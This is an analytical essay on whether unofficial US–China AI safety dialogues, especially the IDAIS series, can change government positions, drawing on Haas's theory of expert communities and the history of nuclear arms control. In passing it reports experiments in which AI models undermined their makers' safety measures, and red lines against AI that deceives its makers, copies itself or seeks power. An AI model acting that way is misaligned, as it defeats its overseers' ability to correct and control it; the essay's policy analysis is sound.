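# Whether like-minded expert circles can still shift state positions on AI

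## Unofficial AI safety dialogues and the theory of expert communities

International AI safety dialogues are meetings where people from several countries discuss how to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Governments hold some of them, but universities, think tanks and charities hold many more. Since 2023, a group of senior Chinese and Western computer scientists has used such meetings to issue joint statements asking governments to restrain AI development. Most of these scientists already thought advanced AI was dangerous before the meetings began. Whether their agreement can influence a government that does not share their view is disputed, and the dispute draws on an older theory of how experts influence foreign policy.

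### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats sort international talks by who takes part. In Track I talks, officials speak for their governments. The main current example in AI is the dialogue between the United States and China. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two governments had established it and that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Track 1.5 talks are unofficial but include some government officials, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) defines them. Track II talks include only private individuals, who may have close contacts in government but speak for themselves.

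Only Track I can commit a state to anything, but it is also the most exposed to politics. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, recalls that China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States the next year, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line meant for such moments, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

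People in a Track II meeting have no such authority to lose, so they can float an idea that an official could not voice without seeming to concede it, and drop it if it goes badly. They can also explain their own side's worries and the reasons for them, and draft proposals. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of such events, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) suggest that participants could work out the details of measures such as licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before release, and the tracking of large computing clusters. They add that if neither country's developers take precautions because each side expects the other to skip them, a published summary showing that experts in both countries are worried might weaken that expectation. Track 1.5 lies in between, since an official hears the idea at first hand and can take it back to the ministry, but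 the government can still say that it endorsed nothing.

The distinctions are less clear in practice. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average than American ones, which may limit what they can say and affects how foreigners interpret it. Taking part is also risky, because colleagues at home may see participants as consorting with an adversary, and officials may see the dialogues as amateurs meddling in foreign policy.

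### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, counts 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West (cited in Kimmel). That is up from eight in an earlier tally, which started in 2022 and also included Track 1.5 dialogues. Not every dialogue on AI is about catastrophic risk, and only two of those eight dealt with the safety of the most capable models.

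The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit that takes no money from AI companies, supports the series. Fynn Heide, one of its two founders, co-wrote the organisers' guide, which has the same date as the first meeting.

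That meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The participants called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance to prevent unacceptable risks from uncontrolled development. In Beijing in March 2024 they drew up a list of "red lines", systems that no developer should build: those that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, help to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. In Venice that September they called AI safety a global public good and said that states should make agreements and set up institutions for AI emergencies, and fund research into verification, meaning ways to check whether a developer's or a state's safety claims are true. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* also proposes that developers should have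 to show their own national authorities that a system will not cross the red lines.

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on deception by AI systems and loss of control, the risk that a system acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. The signatories pointed to experiments in which existing models had undermined their makers' safety measures. They asked governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring from developers. They also called for red lines that outsiders could verify and an international body to coordinate the standards.

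Scientists from both sides have since met in other settings. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which came out of a scientific exchange in May 2026, lists contributors from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that Bengio spoke at a forum in Shanghai in July with Xue Lan, a Tsinghua governance scholar, and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The red lines have also drawn wider support. In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, without specifying what the lines should be. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, many had already signed a 2024 statement with bans similar to those on the Beijing list, so the support is somewhat less new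 than it may appear.

Most IDAIS participants are professors of computer science, joined by some governance specialists and a few people from companies. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Beijing statement. Signatories of the Venice statement included a researcher at Anthropic, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. A serving official of Singapore's media and technology regulator also signed in Venice, which puts that meeting close to Track 1.5. The core group changes little, and Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang signed each of the first three statements. In Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, the scientists then presented their text to policymakers. The organisers say the Chinese officials who heard the red lines proposal in 2024 were enthusiastic, but a polite reception for eminent guests is weak evidence of any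 further effect.

Retired diplomats and military officers hold a different sort of unofficial dialogue, and they generally know less about the technology but much more about what a government will sign. A survey by Kimmel suggests how far apart the two groups might be. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people from the Track II and AI safety world, to rate twelve possible topics for a US–China dialogue on their value in reducing serious risk and the chance that governments could make progress on them. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave a better than even chance of progress to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about almost every topic.

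Kimmel found the poll's thirteen respondents through his own contacts and referrals, so it can indicate a direction at most. It also leaves open who is right, since the former officials' views may reflect realism or merely habit after years of failed talks on other subjects. But the topics rated highest on value and feasibility combined were chemical, biological and nuclear threats, controls on models that could help with biological weapons, and the danger from non-state actors. In most of these, the two governments face a common enemy. Loss of control, the subject that brought the IDAIS scientists together, was not among the highest-rated topics.

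### Haas's theory of expert communities

Guest and colleagues advise organisers to invite people who are keen to work with others on AI safety. They do not think this unfairly biases the dialogue. They argue that international networks of experts, which they call by the academic term "epistemic communities", seem to have helped cooperation in earlier high-stakes cases such as nuclear arms control.

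The standard account of the term comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. An expert community, to use a plainer name, is a network of professionals with recognised competence in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members can come from different disciplines. What makes them a community is that they share four things:

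- values, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem, and so about which policies would lead to which results;
- tests of validity, the criteria by which they weigh evidence and decide what counts as knowledge;
- a policy aim, a set of problems to which they apply their skills in the belief that people will be better off for it.

The IDAIS circle fits most of this well. Its members want to prevent catastrophe, believe that capable systems could escape human control, and have a programme of red lines and verification. The tests of validity are harder to judge. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that evidence was now appearing for several dangers that had been purely theoretical until the past year. But *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018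 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has argued that the security incidents of 2026 mainly reflect engineering failures. AI researchers as a whole therefore do not form an expert community on this question, though the IDAIS scientists plausibly form one within the field. Leaders who consult AI scientists will hear different views depending on whom they ask.

Haas describes three linked steps by which such a group could affect what a state does, which he calls uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. The process starts when leaders face a problem they do not understand, typically because success depends on what other states choose, or because an action has many consequences that nobody can fully estimate. Leaders then need an account of how some physical or social process works, how it interacts with other processes, and what would probably follow if they acted. Guesses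 about a rival's intentions do not help much with this.

Raw data need interpretation, so leaders turn to specialists who can make sense of them. The specialists' advice reflects their wider view of the world. They may tell a leader outright where the national interest lies, or they may point out the important features of the problem and let her work out the interest herself.

In the last step, members of the community gain positions in ministries and international secretariats, and their way of seeing the problem becomes part of how those bodies work. One government may then persuade others. The resulting cooperation can outlast the balance of power in which it began, because the institutions continue to guide behaviour.

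A hypothetical case may clarify the middle step. A president learns that a rival state is about to train an AI system far more capable than any before it. Her generals tell her that the national interest is to get there first, and she agrees because she has no other advice. Then a science adviser explains that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably obey, and that one that escaped its operators could damage foreign networks as easily as domestic ones. The president still wants to keep her country safe, but she now has a reason to care whether the rival tests its system properly. An agreement on testing had seemed like a sacrifice, and now she would make concessions to get one. She has learned nothing new about the rival's intentions. If her adviser had dismissed the risk of losing control, she would have kept the generals' definition of the national interest.

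The story also depends on conditions that the theory takes for granted. The president had an adviser who shared the experts' views, she was unsure enough to listen, and nobody with more influence talked her out of it afterwards. Haas does not claim that experts usually win, and he accepts that they may affect the form of a policy while the distribution of power between states still largely governs how far states follow the experts' preferences. John Ikenberry's study in Haas's special issue covers the economists who helped to plan the British and American economic settlement after the Second World War, and Haas concludes from it that expert agreement was possible only in areas away from the main political fights. AI is hardly such an area. Less than two weeks before Bessent announced the new dialogue, three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American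 models, an accusation that Beijing called groundless, The Straits Times reported.

Under Haas's definition, an expert community must have shared beliefs, so it is not a defect that members of a dialogue think alike. It is not an achievement either, because all four features in the definition describe how the experts relate to one another, and a group could have all four without any minister having heard of it. Critics of the AI dialogues make this point, and defenders reply that nuclear arms control grew out of similar circles.

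Evidence that a statement has reached officials does not show that it changed a state's position either. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the Ditchley and Beijing statements are among the Track II texts that have informed official negotiations. But a text can do that by supplying a phrase or an agenda item without changing what either government wants. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan expects the most important steps for now to be those the United States and China each take at home, which would make domestic officials a more important audience than foreign negotiators. Bengio told Transformer that an international agreement is in the rational interest of various countries. If so, somebody still has to convince their leaders of it, and it remains an open question whether agreement among like-minded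 experts can change what a state wants.

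## The objection that dialogues gather people who already agree

Peter Jones, who has run Track II dialogues and written a handbook about them, thinks organisers rely too much on the same guests. Few people have both good standing in government and the freedom to speak, so the meetings can be dominated by "a small elite who are too similar in their thinking", as he put it in the magazine Canadian Government Executive. Jones mainly meant retired senior officials. The complaint about AI scientists is similar, but most of them have never held office and may be even less likely to be heard.

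Former negotiators come close to making this objection. Kimmel, whose small poll found the Track II group more hopeful than former officials, calls Plan A "wide-eyed". In that scenario, the United States and China declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He doubts that China would accept the openness such a deal needs, and thinks Beijing may see it as a covert way to contain China's rise. He also wants the AI safety community to sharpen its message for policymakers worn down by years of bad-tempered talks and for those who mainly want to win the race, which suggests that the community has not spent much time arguing with them.

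China specialists have a different worry. Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), grants that scientists are right to seek dialogue, but he thinks the growing Western belief that Chinese views on AI safety are converging with Western ones "deserves caution". Dennis Wilder, a former senior US official, was blunter in an exchange that appears in Pekingnology's *When Two American Analysts Lecture The Economist About China*. He asked whether Western reporters in Beijing could now meet only people who "parrot the party line", a question one could also ask about visiting scientists.

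This objection combines two claims. The first is that a joint statement gives outsiders little evidence of what either country's elite thinks. The second is that the people who sign such statements cannot change policy, because they lack access to decision-makers and never practise answering opponents.

### What agreement among invited guests can show

Suppose that 1,000 people in a country matter for AI policy, counting officials, party leaders, chief executives and senior scientists. An outsider believes that either 10% or 60% of them think loss of control is a serious danger, and she considers the two figures equally likely. An organiser invites twelve of them to a dialogue because they hold this view, and all twelve sign a statement that loss of control is a serious danger. He could have found twelve willing signatories whether 100 or 600 people held the view, so the outsider should still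 consider the two figures equally likely after reading the statement.

It would be different if the organiser drew the twelve names by lot. If 60% of the elite held the view, all twelve guests would hold it in about one draw in 480. If only 10% did, they would all hold it in about one draw in 1.9 trillion. Unanimity would then be strong evidence for the higher figure, because it would be almost four billion times as likely at 60% as at 10%.

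Real organisers are somewhere in between, since they misjudge some guests and invite others for different reasons. Say that holding the view makes a person *k* times as likely to get an invitation. If a share *p* of the elite holds it, the expected share among the guests is

*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

With *k* = 20, 69% of the guests hold the view if 10% of the elite does, and 97% if 60% does. Someone in the room could learn something about elite opinion by counting the doubters. With *k* = 200, the shares are about 96% and almost 100%, and twelve guests are too few to tell those apart reliably. People who only read the statement learn less than someone in the room, because a guest who disagrees can leave his name off. Organisers could help a little by publishing how many people declined to come or to sign.

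A joint statement still shows that certain senior people hold a view and will defend it in public. It may also show agreement on matters the organisers did not select for. Scientists who all worry about AI could easily have disagreed about which systems nobody should build, so their agreement on one list of red lines in Beijing is informative. But it does not show how many people outside the circle agree.

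A Chinese signature probably also indicates what the authorities will tolerate. In *Watching the Watchers*, Wenxiang He, a guest author for yaqil, studied more than fifty Chinese commentators on relations with America in the week after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. They disagreed about tactics, such as how long the new stability between the two countries would last, but no senior figure publicly questioned whether China should want stability or whether Xi's overall posture was legitimate. He therefore advises foreign readers to ask where a scholar sits in the permitted range, and what that range reveals, before asking what the scholar personally thinks. He adds that scholars who work in Track II need continued access to foreigners, which gives them reason to sound measured and persuasive, so a guest may sound closer to the hosts than his colleagues at home would.

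These were specialists on America, and computer scientists may be able to speak more freely on a technical subject. Even so, it is useful to know the range of views that participants are permitted to express. David Rennie of The Economist similarly told Wilder that an official line is worth hearing, just as party newspapers are worth reading.

Shared vocabulary can also hide disagreement. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies signed a safety pledge, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, took as a sign of "surprising consensus" between developers in the two countries. Colville compares the pledge with standards that China's internet regulator released three months later. These require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed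 to the standards. Colville infers that "safety" in the pledge probably refers primarily to political security.

This is good evidence that two people can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. It is weaker evidence that Chinese companies do not care about catastrophe, since a company can censor answers about Taiwan and also worry about loss of control. IDAIS, a series of meetings for scientists, held its fifth meeting in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Its statements are less open to the doubt that signers mean different things, because they name particular dangers such as deception and unapproved self-copying.

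American opinion is also hard to judge from public statements, though the error may be in the opposite direction. China Focus reports, from interviews with members of the American foreign-policy community, that many of them frame their recommendations in the language of threat to persuade others. One interviewee called the result "hawkflation". People who hear only each other's public positions may then overestimate support for confrontation. If so, agreement would look more common than it is in a dialogue of sympathetic guests and rarer than it is in the ordinary Washington debate. A confidential survey of people chosen without regard to their views would be more informative than either.

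Behaviour that takes more effort than signing a letter, such as running evaluations, is another kind of evidence. A May analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, considered the results similar to his company's. The analysts conclude that recognition of these risks is "no longer one-sided". But the laboratory's director already belongs to the circle that talks with Bengio, so its work is better evidence that the circle is sincere than that the wider elite agrees with it.

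### Why organisers invite sympathetic guests

Organisers have practical reasons for their choice of guests. John Burton, a former senior Australian diplomat who developed a new kind of conflict dialogue in the early 1960s, thought it useless to invite officials because they would defend their positions, according to CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021). Official US–China talks illustrate the problem he wanted to avoid. According to USIP's *How to Break the Impasse in U.S.-China Crisis Communication*, when trust is low, each side tends to hear the other's words as propaganda, and meetings shrink to prepared talking points and attempts to extract information.

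Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, joined several unofficial AI discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She told NPR, in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, that people spoke more candidly there, partly because they did not have to reach a public consensus. IDAIS seeks a public consensus, which gives its organisers another reason to invite people who are likely to reach one.

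Inviting scientists is meant to limit the influence of politics. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) cites the IDAIS meeting in Beijing as evidence that scientist-led exchanges can continue alongside geopolitical rivalry. In *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* (2024), Xu and Sun complained that foreign-policy and military professionals dominated Track II meetings on AI. They argued that including more scientists and people from industry would shift the discussion towards safety tests and other technical problems. IDAIS is therefore unusual among AI dialogues, and criticism of its guest list does not necessarily apply to the others.

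Guest and colleagues give the most detailed advice on invitations. They recommend participants who want to solve the problem, understand how hard it is, follow the rules of the meeting, are willing to think beyond official positions and have connections to the groups that the dialogue hopes to influence. They also say participants should investigate questions together instead of negotiating, and should understand how little influence the others may have over their own employers. Otherwise trust could suffer when, for example, a company does the opposite of what its researcher recommended at the meeting.

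They also mention a risk in inviting sceptics. They and people they know have repeatedly seen warnings about powerful AI make listeners more interested in having it. An official who doubts that AI could escape control may conclude only that his country should build it first. Somebody who already takes the danger seriously is less likely to draw that conclusion.

Dialogues also risk leaking technical information, because a researcher may find it hard to explain how to make a system safe without explaining how to make it more capable. Guest and colleagues fear that such leaks would lead employers to keep their staff away, speed up the most advanced developers and help more groups learn to build dangerous systems. They advise organisers to choose people who will follow rules against sharing technical details. A separate brief, IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, adds that a participant might reveal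 how capable their country's systems are. It recommends subjects where both risks are low, including red lines, lessons from national regulation and methods for spotting when an AI system behaves in unusual and possibly dangerous ways.

Participants need not agree about everything. Guest and colleagues suggest inviting people with diverse views of the other countries, so that the participants are neither all hawks nor all doves. A dialogue that followed this advice could include an American who distrusts Beijing and fears losing control of AI. But it would probably not include an official who dismisses that risk as science fiction, even though he may be the person the experts most need to persuade.

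### Whether such guests can influence policy

Jones calls the underlying problem the "Autonomy Dilemma". Guests with close ties to government can carry an idea to officials, but they tend to think as officials do. Independent guests may have better ideas, but officials don't know or trust them. Officials are also wary of outside proposals in general, since these can complicate their work or weaken their control of an issue. Jones's only advice to organisers is to stay aware of the problem.

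People who support Track II largely accept that access to the policy process matters. USIP, the United States Institute of Peace, considers unofficial dialogues most successful when they have some connection to the formal policy process. Christian Ruhl, who assesses such projects for donors, advises against funding dialogues without one in Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*. Past US–China dialogues give some grounds for this, since agreement among experts was evidently not enough to establish crisis channels. The two countries have long lacked such channels, although experts have agreed on many possible mechanisms at the Track II level, as Michael Swaine points out in CSIS's *Don't Blink*.

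Some participants in unofficial dialogues have access to government officials. In November 2023 half a dozen senior retired American officers met retired Chinese officers in Beijing, and The Wire China (2024) reports that Pentagon and White House officials asked the Americans to do some probing for them. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), a former US official who takes part in a military AI dialogue says he and others can debrief their old colleagues "over a beer". He also assumes somebody at every meeting is there to collect intelligence on the Americans. He does not mind, because an intelligence report may carry his message to the Chinese government faster than his hosts would.

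Access of this kind can affect official talks. Sarah Beran, the top China official on the US National Security Council when China broke off military talks in 2022, told NPR in an interview carried by KPBS that her side used Track II meetings to float ideas for resuming the talks, then took those ideas back to official channels. In 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks. This is a participant's own account, and Washington already wanted the talks, so the dialogue helped it pursue an existing aim. Experts on loss of control usually have the harder task of persuading a government to want something new.

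They would need practice in argument to do that. Members of the military dialogue worked through scenarios in which an autonomous weapon killed a pilot by mistake, and they realised that neither country would believe the other's claim that it was an accident. The former official thinks this convinced the Chinese participants that general principles were not enough. At another meeting, the Americans were shocked when a Chinese participant, perhaps joking, proposed a 75% safety level and asked whether the price was "one dead American". A meeting where everybody starts from the same fear gives participants less chance to find out where their proposal fails.

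Even a dialogue that includes opponents offers practice only against foreign ones, and the people who can block a proposal are often at home. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in *AI Dialogue with China* that if the United States limits its own AI firms, other countries could catch up or overtake it. A scientist who wants binding red lines needs an answer that would satisfy a senator. She might develop one by testifying in Congress or working in a ministry, so meeting like-minded people at a dialogue does not prove that she lacks one. The guest list alone cannot establish the causal claim, which depends on what the guests do between meetings.

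The objection can therefore be right that a dialogue's statement is poor evidence of elite opinion, but wrong that the participants cannot change policy. If only 10% of the elite shared the view of the twelve invited guests, an outsider could not learn this from the statement they signed. Yet one of the guests could become science adviser to the president a year later and persuade her to support a testing agreement.

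The arms-control reply addresses only whether like-minded experts can gain influence. If ideas of nuclear restraint did spread from a small sympathetic circle to national leaders, then they can, but it would not follow that the experts' early agreement revealed what Washington or Moscow thought at the time. The reply is strongest if the early circle was unrepresentative, because otherwise the experts would have had few people to win over. Someone who relies on this history therefore cannot also treat an IDAIS statement as proof that China's leaders are worried. A critic who shows that the guests are unrepresentative still has to show that they are powerless.

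Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies who takes part in an economic dialogue that covers AI, has a more modest view of what the meetings can do. In a September 2026 NPR interview on KPBS, he said they help each side understand the other's views and likely reactions, and can buy time and prepare for new engagement. But he said they need some support from both governments, and he saw a lack of leadership. "Track Twos don't fill that vacuum," he said. His view is compatible with the arms-control reply if leaders willing to build on that preparation eventually appear.

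### Talks as cover for inaction

Governments may like dialogues because they can point to them instead of acting. Kimmel writes that both Washington and Beijing may have reasons to "want to talk but do nothing". Talks give them something to announce after a difficult summit, make them look responsible and can delay binding rules. He was writing about official talks, but unofficial dialogues are even easier for a government to tolerate.

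The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, supports discussing shared concerns and crisis channels with China because this would not constrain American AI development. It wants participants to watch for any drift towards enforceable limits. To people who think such limits are necessary, this looks much like a substitute for action.

China gives grounds for similar suspicion. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government backed CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the network had no staff or budget of its own, although its leaders included Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, who have both signed IDAIS statements. One would expect a body meant for show to have prominent leaders and few resources, but the same is true of a new body.

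In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former White House official, said that he had met general scepticism about Track II both inside and outside government. He raised it with R. David Edelman, who takes part with him in a seven-year-old dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University. Edelman replied that officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies and rely on outsiders for them. He said that experts can explore where policies might overlap while giving "total deniability" to governments, which can then use some of the results or walk away. He claimed only that a Track II dialogue may contribute better ideas than an official one, not that it has more access.

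This is a reasonable answer to people who think the dialogues useless, but it does not fully answer the charge that they give governments cover. The deniability that lets a government consider an awkward idea also lets it praise the dialogue and ignore the result. However, a dialogue serves as cover only if the government would otherwise have faced pressure to do more, and Kimmel gives no example of a government that escaped such pressure through a dialogue. Some participants also told NPR, in the KPBS report, that the Trump administration engages less with the dialogues than earlier administrations did. This is slight evidence against the charge in the American case, because a government that wanted to use the dialogues as cover would have reason to pay them more attention, unless it thought the official talks would provide better cover.

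## The reply from the history of nuclear arms control

The main source for the arms-control reply is *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), by the political scientist Emanuel Adler, which appeared in the same special issue as Haas's essay. Adler argues that American experts developed the modern idea of nuclear arms control and that the US government chose it as a basis for negotiating with Moscow. The idea then spread to the Soviet Union and gave rise to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the two superpowers agreed to remain almost undefended against each other's missiles.

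Adler describes this as a kind of evolution. Experts come up with new ideas, a government selects some of them, institutions retain those, and the ideas spread to other governments. An idea can fail at any stage, however good it is. The community Adler studied was national, whereas earlier studies had mostly looked at international networks. Its contacts with foreign scientists mainly helped the ideas spread to other governments.

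### The strategists and scientists of 1958 to 1961

In the early nuclear age, American leaders said they wanted disarmament but mostly did not mean it. Saville Davis, whom Adler quotes, recalled that politicians paid lip service to it so as not to offend the gentler part of public opinion. People who thought arms control undesirable or impractical had more influence over policy than its supporters.

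The experts who challenged them came from two main backgrounds. Some were economists and mathematicians connected with RAND, a think tank that worked mostly for the US Air Force. Albert Wohlstetter worked there on how many American bombers and missiles would survive a surprise attack, a question that came to dominate RAND's work. Thomas Schelling, an economist, used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. He argued that two enemies may both want to avoid war, and can then both gain from limiting the weapons that tempt either side to strike first.

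Others were scientists who had worked on weapons. Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came to arms control through the Gaither committee, which in 1957 studied how to protect the United States from nuclear attack. He was its staff director, and later wrote that its conclusions convinced him that such protection was not really feasible. As long as Moscow tried to match the American effort, a major nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people whatever the United States spent on defence.

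In the summer of 1960, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences brought many of these people together for a study session near Boston. Three books came out the next year. Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote *Strategy and Arms Control*, Donald Brennan edited *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security*, and the Australian scholar Hedley Bull published *The Control of the Arms Race* in London. Brennan's collection grew out of a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. Its first printing of 20,000 copies sold out, which was unheard of for such a specialised work.

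These writers distinguished arms control from disarmament. They wanted to make war less likely and less destructive, and did not assume that fewer weapons would always achieve this. Missiles in submarines that an enemy cannot find might be safer than a smaller number in the open, because their owner would not need to fire them at the first alarm.

Most senior American officers found such theories odd, according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler also quotes. If vulnerable Soviet missiles made Moscow quicker to fire, it seemed to follow that the United States should perhaps not aim at them or defend its own cities.

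### Why missile defences can make both sides less safe

The second conclusion became the basis of the ABM Treaty. It is counterintuitive, because an interceptor can only destroy a missile that someone else has fired.

Suppose two countries, Red and Blue, each have 100 single-warhead missiles and no defences. If Red attacks first and fires one missile at each of Blue's, it destroys 70 of them on average. Blue can then fire the remaining 30 at Red's cities. Red's leaders would not accept that for any gain, so they do not attack, and Blue's leaders reason the same way.

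Red now builds 25 interceptors, each of which can stop one warhead. They are not much use against an all-out attack, because 75 of Blue's 100 warheads would still arrive. But if Red struck first, Blue would have only 30 warheads left, and the interceptors would stop all but five. In a crisis, one of Red's generals might consider five hits acceptable. Blue's leaders know this, and they know they can land 75 warheads if they fire first but only five if they wait for Red's attack. Both sides now have more reason to shoot first, even if Red built the interceptors purely for protection.

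Blue would probably want more missiles. With 125, it would have 55 left after Red's attack, and 30 of those would get past the interceptors, as many as before Red built them. An all-out attack by Blue would land 100 warheads on Red, as it would have originally, so neither country would have gained anything from its spending. If Blue feared that Red would soon have 50 interceptors, it might build up to 150 missiles. If Red then stopped at 25 interceptors, an all-out attack would land 125 warheads on its cities, 25 more than if it had never built a defence.

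The argument assumes that interceptors are imperfect and that Blue can afford more missiles. If a perfect defence were cheap, both countries could build one and be safe. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, said in a speech that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. If he was right, the other side could always afford to overwhelm a defence.

### How the ideas entered the American government

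John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961 and made Wiesner his science adviser. McNamara hired analysts from RAND, and in September Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave the subject a permanent staff. This was advisory entry, in which members of an expert circle gain posts or regular access that let them advise decision-makers.

Several of these experts already had access to the White House under Eisenhower, before the summer study met. Wiesner and the physicist Herbert York sat on the first President's Science Advisory Committee. From August 1958 the president's science adviser belonged to the high-level committee that coordinated arms control policy, along with the secretaries of state and defence and the head of the CIA.

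Adler's third stage, retention, is easiest to see in the routines of government. Schelling told a congressional subcommittee in March 1969 that the vulnerability of retaliatory forces had become the main criterion for choosing weapons and for designing agreements with Moscow. He attributed this change in thinking to technological progress and to a decade of "thinking and talking and writing and holding hearings", as well as preparing budgets and negotiating. Schelling was describing the success of his own ideas, so he may have overrated it. But if an official has to show that a new missile would survive an attack before he gets the money for it, he will use the theory even if he has never read it.

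Experts with access could still lose the argument. Wiesner told a White House meeting in January 1967 that missile defences could not protect the country from a Soviet attack. If both countries built them, he said, a nuclear war would kill more people, because each side tends to overbuild in response to the other's defences. He also saw no need for a defence against China, since ordinary deterrence would be enough. President Johnson held back full deployment while he tried to open talks with Moscow. But that September the administration announced Sentinel, a light system against a Chinese attack, with fifteen sites planned in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii.

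Critics of the system then took their case to Congress, where they had to persuade people who did not share their views. In 1969 Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used the same components mainly to protect missile silos. This fit the theory better, because protecting missiles makes retaliation more certain, whereas protecting cities weakens it. The critics opposed Safeguard too. Michael Brenner, a political scientist whom Adler cites, thought their testimony worked because it separated questions that science could answer from questions of judgement. In his view, it discredited earlier administrations' assumption that more arms always bring more security.

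### How the argument reached Moscow

Western experts at first expected to persuade the Soviet side quickly. Johan Holst, who studied the East–West technical talks of the late 1950s, found that Western delegates often thought logical argument would be enough. In the early 1960s analysts at RAND saw no interest in technical arms control among Soviet military planners, although another author that Adler cites noticed some change after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

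Unofficial meetings gave the Americans more time to explain themselves. The Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where they began in 1957, brought together scientists from both blocs. At the conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. Ruina had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, so he knew the technology and the officials who paid for it. A Soviet-American Disarmament Studies Group also met for ten years from 1965. Its members called it the Doty group, after the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was working on its own missile defence, and in November 1964 it first paraded what looked like an interceptor.

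By early 1967 the argument had reached Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, whether or not scientists had brought it to him. He told the British he fully understood that one side's defences spurred the other to develop new offensive weapons, according to a document from the National Security Archive (1967), a research institute in Washington. But he added that if all countries could perfect their defences, nuclear war would be neutralised and mankind could live in peace. In another British record from the archive, he called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy looked for the cheapest way of killing people.

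McNamara made the case to Kosygin in person that June, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch he proposed limiting both countries' offensive and defensive weapons, according to Read's summary of the American record, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. Kosygin answered as if the proposal covered only defences. McNamara corrected him, and so did Johnson that afternoon, but Kosygin replied that he was still shocked by McNamara's speech about costs. Two days later he said that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East should come first.

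A photograph caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by McNamara's talk. In an August letter also held by the Archive, an American diplomat wrote from Moscow to Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the Soviet misunderstanding puzzled him. He wrote that Washington was not trying to freeze an advantage, and he wondered whether the Soviets were thinking about China.

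These exchanges make it hard to believe that Soviet leaders simply lacked the idea until Americans supplied it. Kosygin could state the argument accurately months before the summit. He rejected it because he thought the proposed deal was one-sided and found it indecent to leave people undefended to save money. An expert explaining the theory to him again would not have answered either objection.

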